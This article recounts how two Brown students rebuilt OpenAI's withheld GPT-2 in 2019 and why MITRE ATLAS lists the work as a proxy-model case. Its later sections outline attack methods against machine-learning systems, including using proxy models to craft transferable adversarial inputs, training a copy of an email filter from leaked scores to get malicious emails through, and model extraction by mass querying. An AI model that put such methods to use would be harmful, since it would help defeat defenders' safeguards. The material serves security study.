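# OpenGPT-2: how two Brown University students rebuilt OpenAI's withheld GPT-2 in 2019

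## What OpenAI published of GPT-2 and what it withheld

OpenGPT-2 is a language model that Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two recent master's graduates of Brown University, released on 22 August 2019. They built it as a copy of GPT-2, a model that OpenAI, a research laboratory in San Francisco, had announced that February but declined to publish in full for fear of misuse. Without access to the original model, Gokaslan and Cohen worked from OpenAI's paper, public code and text they collected from the web.

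### Language models, tokens and weights

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. Given the beginning of a passage, GPT-2 computes how likely each possible next piece is. After "The capital of France is", a well-trained model gives "Paris" a high probability and "cheese" a very low one. To produce text, the software picks one of the likely continuations, adds it to the passage and runs the calculation again.

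These pieces are called tokens, and each can be a whole common word, a fragment of a rarer word or a punctuation mark. Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) made GPT-2's tokens with byte pair encoding, as they describe in the GPT-2 paper, *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*. This method starts from the 256 possible values of a single byte and repeatedly merges sequences that often occur together. GPT-2's finished vocabulary has 50,257 entries. The program that cuts text into tokens, called the tokenizer, has to match the model, because the model produces nonsense with a different vocabulary.

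For a text *x* made of the tokens *s₁* to *sₙ*, the model's probability is a product with one factor for each token:

p(x) = p(s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁) × … × p(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)

Each factor is the probability of a token given all the tokens before it. GPT-2 can process up to 1,024 tokens at once, roughly a page or two of English.

The calculation behind each factor depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters, and people usually state a model's size as its parameter count. The parameters start out random. A training program feeds the model real text, checks the probability the model gave to the token that came next, and adjusts every parameter slightly to raise that probability. The values learned over many rounds of this are the model's weights. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and can modify it by fine-tuning, which means training it a little further on a chosen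 kind of text.

A few pages are enough to describe the design of a model like GPT-2, but no one can work out the weights from that description. To get them, someone has to train a model or copy the weights from someone who has. Copying is easy because 1.5 billion weights, at four bytes each, fill a file of about 6 gigabytes. A laboratory that has put such a file online cannot take it back.

### GPT-2 in February 2019

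OpenAI's blog post *Better language models and their implications* (14 February 2019) introduced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. OpenAI had trained it to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. GPT-2 had more than ten times the parameters of its predecessor, GPT, and more than ten times the training data. Both were transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models since 2017.

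The model could continue any opening in the same style, often coherently for a page or more. It could also do some tasks it had not been specifically trained for, such as translating or answering questions about a passage, though much less well than the best specialised systems. It was stronger at predicting text, and Radford and colleagues reported record results on seven of eight standard datasets without training it on any of them.

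OpenAI was fairly open about the model's weaknesses. Getting a good sample took a few tries. About half the samples were reasonable on subjects common in the training data, such as Brexit or Miley Cyrus. The model could do badly on technical or obscure subjects. Some texts repeated themselves or changed topic abruptly, and some described fires burning under water.

OpenAI named the training data WebText. Earlier researchers had used Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages, but much of it is unintelligible. Radford and colleagues wanted pages that a person had judged worth reading. Hiring people to check pages would have cost too much, so they relied on Reddit users and collected all 45 million outbound links that had earned at least 3 karma (Reddit's score of users' approval). For the version that trained GPT-2, they dropped links created after December 2017, extracted the text,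 removed duplicates and cleaned the rest with rules of thumb. They also removed Wikipedia, because many test datasets draw on it and the overlap could have distorted the results. Just over 8 million documents remained.

### The published and the withheld parts

In February OpenAI made these parts of GPT-2 public:

- the technical paper, with the design of the model in four sizes and the recipe for WebText in outline;
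- the weights of the smallest size, with 124 million parameters;
- the tokenizer, which came with the small model and is the same for all four sizes;
- the sampling code, meaning the software that runs a trained model and generates text.

It kept back the following:

- the weights of the three larger sizes, including the 1.5-billion-parameter model to which the name GPT-2 properly belonged;
- the WebText dataset;
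- the training code, which turns a dataset and a random model into a trained one.

The paper gave many of the details needed to fill these gaps, including the number of layers and the width of each model, the vocabulary, the length of text the model takes in and the number of text sequences in each training step (512). Radford and colleagues wrote that for each model size they had hand-tuned the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, but they did not publish the values. They also described only briefly how they cleaned WebText. In *OpenGPT-2*, the post that announced the replica, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues complained that this description offered "minimal details" and said they could not tell whether their own filters matched OpenAI's.

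Anyone rebuilding GPT-2 could use its published design and tokenizer but still needed a dataset, a training program and a great deal of computing time. Reddit's links were public and transformers were well known, so the obstacles were mostly labour and money.

### OpenAI's reasons

The phrase "too dangerous to release", widely associated with GPT-2, does not appear in OpenAI's announcement. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell quotes it from what she calls an "overwrought headline", alongside OpenAI's own wording, "concerns about malicious applications".

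OpenAI listed four such applications: writing misleading news articles, impersonating people online, mass-producing abusive or fake posts for social media, and mass-producing spam and phishing messages (which trick people into handing over passwords or money). People could already do all four by hand, but OpenAI argued that a model that wrote passable text on demand would make them cheap, just as synthetic images, audio and video were making other kinds of forgery cheap. It expected disinformation campaigns to benefit. OpenAI also worried about how easily users could steer the model. To demonstrate this, its researchers had fine-tuned GPT-2 on Amazon reviews so that it could write reviews with a chosen star rating.

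OpenAI acknowledged that some researchers already had the technical capacity to reproduce and publish its results. It expected that withholding the weights would limit "the initial set of organizations who may choose to do this" and give the AI community more time to discuss the implications of such systems. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), by researchers at Stanford University, later described the decision as an attempt to gain time to test the model for bias, prepare for misuse and let society get used to large language models.

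OpenAI was arguing for delay, and the value of that delay depended on how many groups could copy the model and how long they would need. OpenAI did not estimate either in its February post. It called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. It pointed out that researchers in biotechnology and computer security had long debated when to publish risky work, and it wanted AI researchers to start the same debate. It promised to return to the subject in six months.

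### Four releases in nine months

In February, OpenAI gave no schedule for releasing the larger models. In May, it updated the original post to describe a method it called staged release, which means publishing a family of models gradually, smaller ones first, and studying the effects of each release before the next. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), a paper on ways of releasing AI systems, uses GPT-2 as its example of the method.

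| Release date | Parameters | Count as first published | Layers | Accuracy on LAMBADA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 February 2019 | 124 million | 117 million | 12 | 46.0% |
| May 2019 | 355 million | 345 million | 24 | 55.5% |
| 20 August 2019 | 774 million | 762 million | 36 | 60.1% |
| November 2019 | 1.5 billion (1,558 million) | 1,542 million | 48 | 63.2% |

The two columns of sizes differ because OpenAI miscounted. Its early posts and the paper listed the two smallest models at 117 and 345 million parameters, and many articles from 2019 still carry those numbers. OpenAI corrected them in the notes to its public code. Readers can check the correction using the published design. A transformer layer of this type has about 12 times the square of its width in parameters, so 12 layers with a width of 768 have about 85 million. The table that stores 768 numbers for each of the 50,257 tokens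 adds nearly 39 million more, for a total of about 124 million.

OpenAI explained in its report *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) that it staged the release because larger models tend to write more coherently and so carry more risk. The scores Radford and colleagues reported on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, give some idea of what each release added. The passages are chosen so that people need at least 50 tokens of context to get the word right. The gains shrink with size: the score rises nine and a half points from the smallest model to the next, and about three from the 774-million-parameter model to the full one. By 20 August the public therefore had a model that scored close to the withheld one, though LAMBADA is only a rough guide to how persuasive a page of text is.

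In May OpenAI published a collection of text generated by all four models, with around 250,000 samples for each setting, so that outsiders could study the full model's output without having the model. It also released a portion of WebText and a simple detector for machine-written text. OpenAI was now willing to release the 355-million-parameter model. It judged the risk of misuse to be higher than for the smallest model but substantially lower than for the largest, and said many groups could already train an equally capable model. In its release decisions, it now also considered how likely others were to replicate and publish the models, and when they might do so.

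OpenAI gave a few research partners access to the larger models before the public. Partners at Cornell University, the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, the University of Oregon and the University of Texas at Austin studied how people respond to the model's text, how extremists might use the model, what biases it has and how well software can detect its output. Some partners received the model itself, and others received an interface for generating text. Solaiman and colleagues printed a summary of the standard contract, under which a partner could not pass the model to third parties or use it commercially. A partner also had to report on its research every four weeks and send OpenAI any manuscript 30 days before submitting it to a publisher. OpenAI could block publication, but only on safety grounds.

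OpenAI released the full model in November. It acknowledged that others had already released larger language models, but it completed the staged release so that future developers would have a full example to learn from.

### The position on 20 August 2019

When OpenAI released the 774-million-parameter model, it reported that it had spoken since February with "more than five groups who have replicated GPT-2". It did not name them or say which of the four sizes they had reproduced. VentureBeat put the number at five. OpenAI also wrote in its announcement that nobody had yet publicly released a language model of the full size, 1,558 million parameters, although several organisations had built the systems to train one or had publicly discussed how to do it.

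OpenAI took this as evidence that coordination between laboratories was "difficult, but possible". There was some support for that view. Hugging Face, a language software company, had kept some of its own models private. The University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI had at first held back the larger versions of Grover, a GPT-2-style model for generating and detecting fake news. Solaiman and colleagues record that Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, replicated GPT-2 and announced that he would publish the result, then changed his mind after talking to researchers. Meanwhile, the chip maker Nvidia had trained a model of the same type with 8.3 billion parameters, more than five times the size of the model OpenAI was withholding.

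Enough groups could now build a full-size model that keeping one from the public depended on each of them separately deciding to wait. OpenAI could talk only to the groups it knew about, and it noted that even those conversations were hard to arrange, because they touched on proprietary systems and it was often unclear whom to approach. It planned to publish the 1.5-billion-parameter model "in a few months" unless a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter model gave it a reason not to. MITRE, a US non-profit that keeps a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, dates the Brown release to 22 August, two days after OpenAI announced this plan.

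## How the Brown team rebuilt the model and how close it came

Gokaslan and Cohen were 23 and 24 when they released OpenGPT-2, WIRED reported in August 2019. They wrote the post announcing the model with two other Brown computer scientists, Ellie Pavlick and Stefanie Tellex. The four described the replication as the work of two master's students "with no prior experience in language modeling", though both students had degrees in computer science.

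They assembled the text themselves, adapted a training program from another university's project and got the computing time free from Google.

### Collecting the text

OpenAI had outlined how it made WebText, so the students knew where to look. They collected links from Reddit posts with more than 3 upvotes, using Pushshift, a continuously updated archive of Reddit posts and comments. OpenAI's cutoff was at least 3, so the Brown rule, read literally, was one vote stricter. To download the pages, they modified a scraper that another programmer had published under the name OpenWebText. They called their dataset the OpenWebTextCorpus, which most people shorten to OpenWebText.

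Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for "openwebtext"* gives the order of the work, and the team's post fills in some of the details:

1. They removed repeated links and links to files unlikely to hold usable text, such as videos, PDFs and style sheets. Like OpenAI, they also left out Wikipedia.
2. They shuffled the remaining links and divided them among several machines, which downloaded the pages in parallel.
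3. They extracted the text from each page with Newspaper, a Python library for pulling articles out of web pages.
4. They dropped pages that were not in English, using fastText, a text-classification program from Facebook.
5. They removed near-duplicates.
6. They removed documents shorter than 128 tokens, because short documents tended to be less coherent.

This left 8,013,769 documents and about 40 gigabytes of text, or roughly 5,000 characters per document. WebText also had just over 8 million documents and 40 gigabytes of text, and both collections stop at December 2017. Despite their similar sizes, the two datasets may contain different pages.

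The corpus was ready well before the model. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, dates the repository for the corpus's web page to 29 April 2019, almost four months before OpenGPT-2's release.

### How near-duplicate removal works

A news agency's story may appear on fifty websites, each with a different headline or closing line, and training a model on all fifty wastes effort on the same sentences. Searching only for identical files would miss these copies, so the Brown team measured how much any two documents overlapped.

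They broke each document into 5-grams, which are runs of five consecutive units. Taking words as the units, consider two short texts:

- Text A: "The city will close the old bridge on Monday"
- Text B: "The city will close the old bridge on Friday"

Each has nine words and therefore five 5-grams.

| 5-gram | Text A | Text B |
|---|---|---|
| the city will close the | yes | yes |
| city will close the old | yes | yes |
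| will close the old bridge | yes | yes |
| close the old bridge on | yes | yes |
| the old bridge on Monday | yes | no |
| the old bridge on Friday | no | yes |

The usual measure of overlap between two sets is the Jaccard similarity, the number of items they share divided by the number of different items in both together:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Here the similarity is 4/6, or about 0.67. The Brown team's threshold was 0.5, so these texts count as near-duplicates and only one should stay. For two documents of equal length, a similarity above 0.5 means they share more than two thirds of their 5-grams.

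In texts this short, the result depends heavily on where the change falls. If text B instead read "The city will shut the old bridge on Monday", the two texts would share only one of nine distinct 5-grams, the similarity would be 0.11, and both would be kept. Long documents are much less sensitive. Changing one word in the middle of a 500-word article alters 5 of its 496 5-grams and leaves the similarity at 0.98.

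Eight million documents form about 32 trillion pairs, too many to compare one by one. The team therefore used locality-sensitive hashing to find likely matches. OpenWebText2's *WebText Background*, the documentation of a later dataset, identifies the variant as MinHash. A hash function gives every 5-gram an effectively random number, and the program records the smallest number in each document. Each 5-gram in two documents is equally likely to have the smallest number overall. The two recorded numbers match only when that 5-gram occurs in both documents, so the chance of a match equals the Jaccard similarity. With 100 hash functions, texts A and B would match about 67 times. The program groups documents by these numbers and looks for duplicates only within each group.

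### Adapting Grover

Gokaslan and Cohen used the training code for Grover, a model that Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) described in *Defending Against Neural Fake News*. Grover had the same architecture as GPT-2, and its largest version had the same 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters. It had been trained on 120 gigabytes of news articles from Common Crawl. The Brown team instead trained a new model from scratch on OpenWebText, after converting the text into tokens with the tokenizer that OpenAI had released.

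They had to change the training objective, the quantity that the program tries to make as small as possible. GPT-2's objective follows from the product of probabilities that defines a language model. For a text of *n* tokens it is the average negative logarithm of the probabilities:

L = −(1/n) × [ln p(s₁) + ln p(s₂ | s₁) + … + ln p(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)]

If the model gives the correct next token a probability close to 1, that token adds almost nothing to L. A token given a probability of 1 in 1,000 adds about 6.9 before averaging.

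Grover uses the same kind of sum on differently arranged text. Zellers and colleagues wanted to generate a complete news article to order, so they treated each one as five fields: the website's domain, the date, the authors, the headline and the body. Their model covers the joint probability of all five:

p(domain, date, authors, headline, body)

Special tokens mark where each field begins and ends. The program randomly splits an article's fields into two groups, places one group before the other, and trains the model to predict the tokens in that order. The headline can come before the body in one pass and after it in another, so the finished model can write an article for a given headline or a headline for a given article.

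GPT-2 has no such fields and reads plain text from left to right. Zellers and colleagues had already trained Grover on the article body alone 35% of the time, so that it could also write without any context. In those cases its task was close to GPT-2's, which made the switch to plain text a smaller change.

Grover also supplied a learning rate, which OpenAI had not disclosed for GPT-2. Zellers and colleagues raised the rate gradually to a maximum of 0.0001 over the first 10,000 training steps, then lowered it. Each step used 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens, the same batch size and length as GPT-2. Gokaslan and colleagues kept Grover's settings largely unchanged.

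One of these settings was the method for adjusting weights, chosen to save memory. Adam, a common method, stores two running averages for every weight, which takes another 12 gigabytes for 1.5 billion weights at four bytes a number. Zellers and colleagues found that this made training their largest model "all but impossible," so they used Adafactor, which compresses one of the averages to one number for each row and column of a table of weights. For a table of 1,600 by 1,600 weights, Adafactor stores 3,200 numbers for that average, while Adam stores 2.56 million.

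### The $50,000 estimate

Gokaslan and colleagues estimated that training the model from scratch with their code took about $50,000 worth of cloud computing, which Google provided free through its TensorFlow Research Cloud, a programme for researchers. They added that slower hardware would cut the cost considerably.

The Grover paper shows how Zellers and colleagues calculated their costs, which allows a comparison with the Brown team's estimate. They trained their largest model for 800,000 steps over two weeks on 256 cores of Google's TPU v3, a chip designed for neural networks. At $0.30 per core per hour, that comes to roughly $25,800, which they reported as $25,000. Collecting the news articles cost another $10,000 in Amazon cloud credits. The Brown estimate for training alone is about twice Grover's.

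OpenAI seems to have spent a similar amount. Willison, in *13 posts tagged "gpt-2"*, quotes a January 2026 calculation by Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI. He calculated that the original training run used 32 TPU v3 chips for 168 hours at $8 an hour each, or about $43,000.

These prices all cover a single successful run. They leave out salaries and failed runs, and a failed run costs as much as a successful one of the same length.

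### Measuring the copy against GPT-2

Researchers usually compare language models by perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. It comes directly from the training objective:

perplexity = e^L

Suppose a model gives the four tokens of a short text the probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. Their product is 1/256, and the perplexity is the fourth root of 256, which is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A lower perplexity is better, and a perfect predictor would score 1.

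The gap between OpenAI's own smallest and largest GPT-2 models is an example of a large difference. On WikiText-2, a test made from Wikipedia articles, the smallest has a perplexity of 29.41 and the largest 18.34, according to a Hugging Face forum discussion, *Evaluation results in training GPT-2 on WikiText-2*.

Gokaslan and colleagues reported that OpenGPT-2 and GPT-2 had similar perplexities on most of the datasets they tried, despite differences in training data. Miles Brundage, who worked on policy at OpenAI, told WIRED that the model seemed, from these figures, slightly less powerful than the full GPT-2, and that nobody had yet had time to test it properly.

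Even a slightly weaker copy was a considerable achievement, as an earlier attempt shows. Connor Leahy, the Munich student who decided against publishing his replica, had also trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters, for around a week on hardware he described as more powerful than OpenAI's. In *Addendum*, a follow-up to his announcement, he published these perplexities:

| Test | GPT-2 | Leahy's model |
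|---|---|---|
| WikiText-2 | 18.67 | 43.79 |
| LAMBADA | 8.63 | 109.47 |
| Penn Treebank | 36.51 | 202.29 |

On WikiText-2, Leahy's model did worse than the smallest GPT-2, which has less than a tenth of the parameters. He blamed differences in his training setup and settings. He had also made mistakes in testing, including letting training and test data mix, and needed OpenAI's help to discover the gap. The right model size and enough hardware were clearly not sufficient to match GPT-2's performance. The Brown team used settings that had already worked for a model of the same design and size, which probably explains much of their better result.

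Perplexity also doesn't measure how well a model does the other tasks that GPT-2 could do without special training. Radford and colleagues reported that GPT-2 scored 55 out of 100 on CoQA, a set of conversations about short passages. That score matched or beat three of four earlier systems that had been trained on CoQA's own examples. In their post, Gokaslan and colleagues compared only perplexities, so readers could not tell whether their copy did equally well on these tasks.

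### Reading the output

WIRED gave the replica the opening "The problem with America is". The resulting text described Americans as "imprisoned in our own set of lies" and soon praised Donald Trump. When the magazine tried OpenAI's model earlier in the year, it got a passage connecting Hillary Clinton with George Soros. WIRED found the two models similar. Both produced fluent text with frequent nonsensical leaps and traces of Reddit's political arguments. Users could not direct either model to include particular facts or points of view.

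The Brown team published one long sample from their model, using an opening from OpenAI's February announcement: "Recycling is good for the world. NO! YOU COULD NOT BE MORE WRONG!!" 乾明 (2019), in *中文版GPT-2可用于写小说写新闻*, an article for the Chinese technology site QbitAI, printed parts of both models' continuations. GPT-2's text attacks recycling throughout and includes the claim that recycling contributes to obesity and heart disease. OpenGPT-2's text begins by complaining that recycling takes time, money and energy, but gradually shifts to supporting it. It warns about plastic in the oceans and ends by inviting the reader to join a recycling network.

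GPT-2's sample kept to its argument better on this prompt. One pair of samples is weak evidence, though, because both models choose words partly at random and OpenAI had said that a good sample took a few tries. Readers on Reddit disagreed about the replica's quality, according to 乾明. Gwern Branwen, a writer who generated a great deal of poetry with GPT-2, judged in *GPT-2 Neural Network Poetry* that the replica's samples were good, "if perhaps not quite as good" as those of OpenAI's full model, which agrees with Brundage's reading of the figures. Branwen also noted that a desktop graphics card could run the replica at the time but could not fine-tune it.

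### What the team could not match or check

The Brown team had to guess at OpenAI's cleaning rules. OpenAI published a sample of about 260,000 WebText documents, but only after the team had released OpenWebText, too late for them to use it. Gokaslan and colleagues found that the sampled documents ranged from 40 to 1,024 tokens, while OpenWebText had a minimum of 128 tokens and no maximum. The two minimums are not directly comparable, because the team did not count OpenWebText's tokens with GPT-2's tokenizer.

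OpenWebText therefore lacks many short pages of the kind WebText included. The difference among the longest documents is harder to interpret, because 1,024 tokens is also the most GPT-2 can process at once, and OpenAI may have cut or selected the published documents to fit.

The team tried several times to ask OpenAI about GPT-2 and how it had run its tests. Such details can change the results. For example, the full GPT-2's WikiText-2 perplexity is 18.34 in one of the comparisons above and 18.67 in the other. Gokaslan and Cohen wrote to the GPT-2 paper's lead author and told WIRED that they never heard back. An OpenAI spokesperson said that the researcher "gets a lot of email" and that the laboratory's policy team monitored a separate address, advertised in OpenAI's blog posts, for discussions about GPT-2. The two sides made contact on the day OpenGPT-2 was released, after a tweet about it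 began to circulate.

OpenAI had helped Leahy measure his model. Because of the missed emails, the Brown team published its comparison without such a check, and OpenAI lost the chance to discuss the release beforehand.

### OpenWebText after 2019

OpenAI did not release WebText in full, so researchers who wanted similar training data used the Brown version, OpenWebText. Facebook used it for RoBERTa, a language model based on Google's BERT. According to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023), OpenWebText was the most downloaded of some 20,000 datasets on Hugging Face from February into April 2023. Downloads peaked at about 1.2 million in February and were still close to 500,000 a month in April. Gokaslan and Cohen, by then doctoral students at Cornell University and the University of Texas at Austin, suspected that the new chatbots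 had caused the surge, but they had no earlier figures for comparison because they had previously offered the files only on Google Drive. Downloads are also a poor measure of the number of users, since one program can fetch the same dataset many times.

The text in the corpus belongs to the people who wrote the pages. Gokaslan and Cohen waived only their own rights in the packaging, and they promised to remove material from the next release if its owners made a legitimate request.

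The corpus has a successor, OpenWebText2, which adds pages from after 2017 and pages in other languages. Its makers published the code for every stage, partly because the original OpenWebText code was no longer available.

The original OpenWebText remains in use for research. Sahoo, Gokaslan and colleagues catalogued it in *OpenWebText Corpus* (2024) as a dataset for one of their own papers. In *Reproducing GPT2 125M* (2025), a programmer retraining the smallest GPT-2 compared OpenWebText with a similar amount of text from FineWeb, a newer web dataset, and found that the model trained on FineWeb scored better on a separate test.

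## Why MITRE ATLAS lists the replication as a case study in proxy models

In October 2020, fourteen months after its release, OpenGPT-2 was added to the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, a catalogue of attacks on machine-learning systems. The catalogue later became MITRE ATLAS, which still lists it as case AML.CS0007. MITRE presents it as an example of building a proxy model, which an attacker can study or use offline in place of the target model. The Brown team built its copy much as such an attacker would, but it had no target, so the case only partly fits the category.

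### How ATLAS describes an attack

ATLAS stands for Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), the data file behind the public website, contains four main kinds of entry:

- A tactic is a goal the attacker has at some stage, such as Reconnaissance (gathering information about the target) or Exfiltration (stealing data or models). There are 16.
- A technique is a method of reaching that goal. Some techniques have narrower sub-techniques, which MITRE numbers after a dot.
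- A case study breaks down a real attack or a demonstration into steps, and matches each step to a technique and a tactic.
- A mitigation is a defensive measure, with a list of the techniques it should hinder.

Much of this layout comes from ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer systems. MITRE's release notes, *October 2021* (2021), list 15 case studies and 14 tactics taken from ATT&CK. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) gives 33 case studies as of September 2025, and by July 2026 the numbering had reached AML.CS0067. The GPT-2 case is one of the oldest, with the same creation date as the whole collection, 23 October 2020.

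### The five steps of the case

| Step | Tactic | Technique | What the Brown team did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reconnaissance | Search Open Technical Databases (AML.T0000) | Read what OpenAI had published about GPT-2 |
| 2 | Resource Development | Acquire Public AI Artifacts: Models (AML.T0002.001) | Obtained the code for Grover |
| 3 | Resource Development | Acquire Public AI Artifacts: Datasets (AML.T0002.000) | Rebuilt WebText as OpenWebText |
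| 4 | Resource Development | Acquire Infrastructure: AI Development Workspaces (AML.T0008.000) | Got free computing time from Google |
| 5 | AI Attack Staging | Create Proxy AI Model: Train Proxy via Gathered AI Artifacts (AML.T0005.000) | Gave Grover's code GPT-2's training objective and trained a model on OpenWebText |

MITRE's outline is right, but it simplifies some steps. In step 1, MITRE writes that the researchers learned GPT-2's "training hyper-parameters" (settings such as the learning rate) from public documentation. OpenAI had not published the learning rates, and the team used Grover's settings, as MITRE notes in step 5. In step 3, MITRE writes that the team recreated the dataset from the GPT-2 paper, but OpenWebText was an approximation. The Threat Matrix's *Case Studies Page* had used the more cautious phrase "similar datasets".

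The computing step matches its listed technique least well. MITRE's definition describes attackers who may try to use free cloud services anonymously and may use several workspaces to avoid detection, but Gokaslan and Cohen used their academic credentials and published the result under their own names.

### What a proxy model is for

An attacker who can only send inputs to someone else's model learns about it slowly, may have to pay for each attempt and risks being noticed. With a similar model, or proxy, on their own computer, they can make as many attempts as they like in private. They also have its weights, so they can calculate which small change to an input would alter the output most. Inputs that fool the proxy often transfer, meaning they also fool the target, because models that learned the same task from similar data tend to share some mistakes.

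According to MITRE, a proxy model trained on gathered materials can be used to develop attacks that need more access to the target than the attacker has, or to check, without interacting with the target, that an existing attack works.

MITRE's security testers used a proxy model in 2020 to attack a commercial face identification service. They first used a valid account to find out which people the service could recognise. They then collected public data, trained the proxy on it and used the proxy to design a visual pattern that would confuse face recognition. They optimised the pattern to keep working under changing conditions, printed it and placed it in view of the real system, which then misidentified people as planned.

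Attackers can also train a proxy on the target's outputs. In 2019, researchers at Silent Break Security noticed that ProofPoint, an email filter, left its scores in message headers. They sent many emails through the filter, collected the scores and trained a small neural network to predict them. The copy helped them find words that raised a message's score, such as "calculation" and "asset", and words that lowered it, such as "unsub". They used this knowledge to write malicious emails that the real filter let through.

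### How well the GPT-2 case fits

Both of those teams built a proxy to defeat a particular product. Gokaslan and Cohen never queried the withheld model and did not use their copy to attack anything. MITRE's list of steps for the case therefore stops at AI Attack Staging, the tactic for preparing an attack, and has no step under Impact, the tactic for the damage an attack does.

MITRE labels the case an "exercise", while some other entries are "incidents". Readers can infer little from the label about whether anyone attacked a system, since MITRE also applies it to the face identification and ProofPoint cases. The harm MITRE warns of is more informative, which is that a bad actor with enough skill and computing power could have replicated GPT-2 and put the copy to harmful use before defenders were ready. Someone who wants to mass-produce fake news needs a model that writes well and has no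 reason to attack OpenAI's, so they would use the copy in place of GPT-2 rather than to rehearse an attack on it.

The case was also an odd choice by the Threat Matrix's own standards. According to the *Case Studies Page*, its compilers selected cases for their impact on machine-learning systems in production. They asked people submitting new cases to consider whether the attack exploited a vulnerability and targeted a production, commercial system. In August 2019 the full GPT-2 was a research model that OpenAI did not sell, and the replication exposed none of its weights. But the compilers also wanted a range of attacks that included model replication, and the Brown work is a well-documented example. An attacker with a target could follow the same five steps and then continue to a sixth.

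### Replication and extraction

The Threat Matrix calls the Brown work "model replication NOT model extraction". It distinguishes the two by fidelity, meaning how closely the copy matches the original. It describes a replicated model as one that does the same job but usually less faithfully, and an extracted model as one comparable to the original.

Fidelity is a poor way to separate replication from extraction, because if the Brown team had trained a better copy, its work would have moved closer to extraction without any more contact with OpenAI's model. The compilers also applied the distinction inconsistently. They described a copy of commercial translation systems as having near-production quality but still called it replication.

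ATLAS now separates the cases by method. Its entries for Train Proxy via Replication (AML.T0005.001) and Extract AI Model (AML.T0024.002) are worded almost identically. In both, the attacker queries a private model many times and trains another model on its answers. MITRE classes the first as preparation for an attack and the second as theft, for example by someone who wants to avoid paying for each query. The Brown team trained its model on web pages and made no queries, so its work falls under AML.T0005.000.

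MITRE's use of "replication" is confusing. In the title of AML.T0005.001, it means copying a model through queries, which most people call model extraction. MITRE also titles the Brown case "GPT-2 Model Replication", although nobody queried GPT-2 to make the copy.

AVID (2023), a public database of AI vulnerabilities, repeats MITRE's description of the case word for word but classifies it as "Model theft". That label is misleading because OpenAI lost no files, and the Brown team obtained neither the withheld weights nor any outputs collected by querying the model. Everything the team used from OpenAI was material the company had chosen to publish.

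*Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems* (2020), by Eric Wallace, Mitchell Stern and Dawn Song of the University of California, Berkeley, shows what extraction involves. The researchers had a commercial service translate English sentences from sources such as Wikipedia and trained an imitation model on the resulting pairs. They then searched for inputs that made the imitation model fail and tried them on the real services. In one example, they changed "100°F" to "102°F" in an English sentence, and Google's German translation gave the temperature as 22°C instead of about 39°C.

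MITRE's entry for this work, AML.CS0005, also begins with published papers, similar datasets and similar model designs. It differs from the OpenGPT-2 entry at the fourth step, when the researchers start querying the target, which gives the owner a chance to respond. Wallace and colleagues proposed a defence in which the service sometimes returns a different translation, chosen to push the imitation model's training in the wrong direction. This made the copy worse and reduced the number of attacks that transferred, but it also somewhat lowered the service's own quality and speed. OpenAI could not have used such a defence against the Brown team, because the team's training data did not come from GPT-2.

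Extraction has since been done on a much larger scale. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to send its Claude models more than 16 million queries, and had trained their own models on the answers, a method called distillation. MITRE lists this as an incident (AML.CS0056). The method resembles the Berkeley work, but some of the harm is the kind MITRE feared from a copied GPT-2, because the new models lack Claude's safeguards and people could misuse them directly. MITRE records that possible misuse as an Impact step in the Anthropic case, whereas its GPT-2 entry warns of misuse without listing such a step.

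### Which mitigations would have helped

MITRE lists two mitigations for AML.T0005.000. The first, Limit Public Release of Information (AML.M0000), is for organisations to publish less about the technology in their products. The second, Limit Model Artifact Release (AML.M0001), is to limit the release of data, algorithms, model designs and saved weights. OpenAI was already doing much of the second. The table shows what stricter secrecy could still have removed.

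| What the Brown team used | Who supplied it | Mitigation that would have removed it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2's design and batch size | OpenAI | Either |
| The outline of how to make WebText | OpenAI | Limit Public Release of Information |
| The tokenizer | OpenAI | Limit Model Artifact Release |
| Training code and learning rate | Grover's authors | Neither |
| Reddit links, scraper and text filters | Pushshift, independent programmers and Facebook | Neither |
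| Computing time | Google | Neither |

OpenAI had no control over the items in the last three rows. It may have had some indirect influence over Grover, which used GPT-2's architecture. If OpenAI had not published that architecture, Zellers and colleagues would have had to work out more of their own design. They could still have started from earlier published transformers, including OpenAI's first GPT.

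The missing items also had substitutes. The team could have made its own tokenizer with byte pair encoding, a known method, and trained the model on news articles from Common Crawl, like those used to train Grover. The result would have resembled GPT-2 less, but it might have written just as well. MITRE claims only that these mitigations reduce an attacker's ability to make an "accurate" proxy model. Accuracy matters much more to someone who needs attacks to transfer to a target than to someone who wants a good text generator, which was the danger OpenAI had in mind.

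Limits on the number and rate of queries (AML.M0004) would not have hindered the replication, and MITRE does not list them for AML.T0005.000. They defend against extraction, though a limit on each account may not be enough. The campaigns Anthropic reported averaged fewer than 700 queries per account, which a legitimate customer could easily reach. MITRE advises companies to watch for people who spread their requests over many accounts.

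MITRE lists no mitigation for the computing step, even though computing time was the one major input the students could not download. They needed a provider to give them access.

Secrecy also makes research harder, a problem MITRE does not discuss in either mitigation. MITRE wrote both for companies' products, and a company can often keep a product's design private without hurting anyone else's work. Researchers, however, need such details to check or build on each other's results. The Brown team struggled to compare its model with GPT-2 because OpenAI had described its data cleaning and tests only briefly. Less disclosure would also have hindered work on defences such as Grover, which can detect machine-written fake news.

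## What the replica showed about withholding model weights

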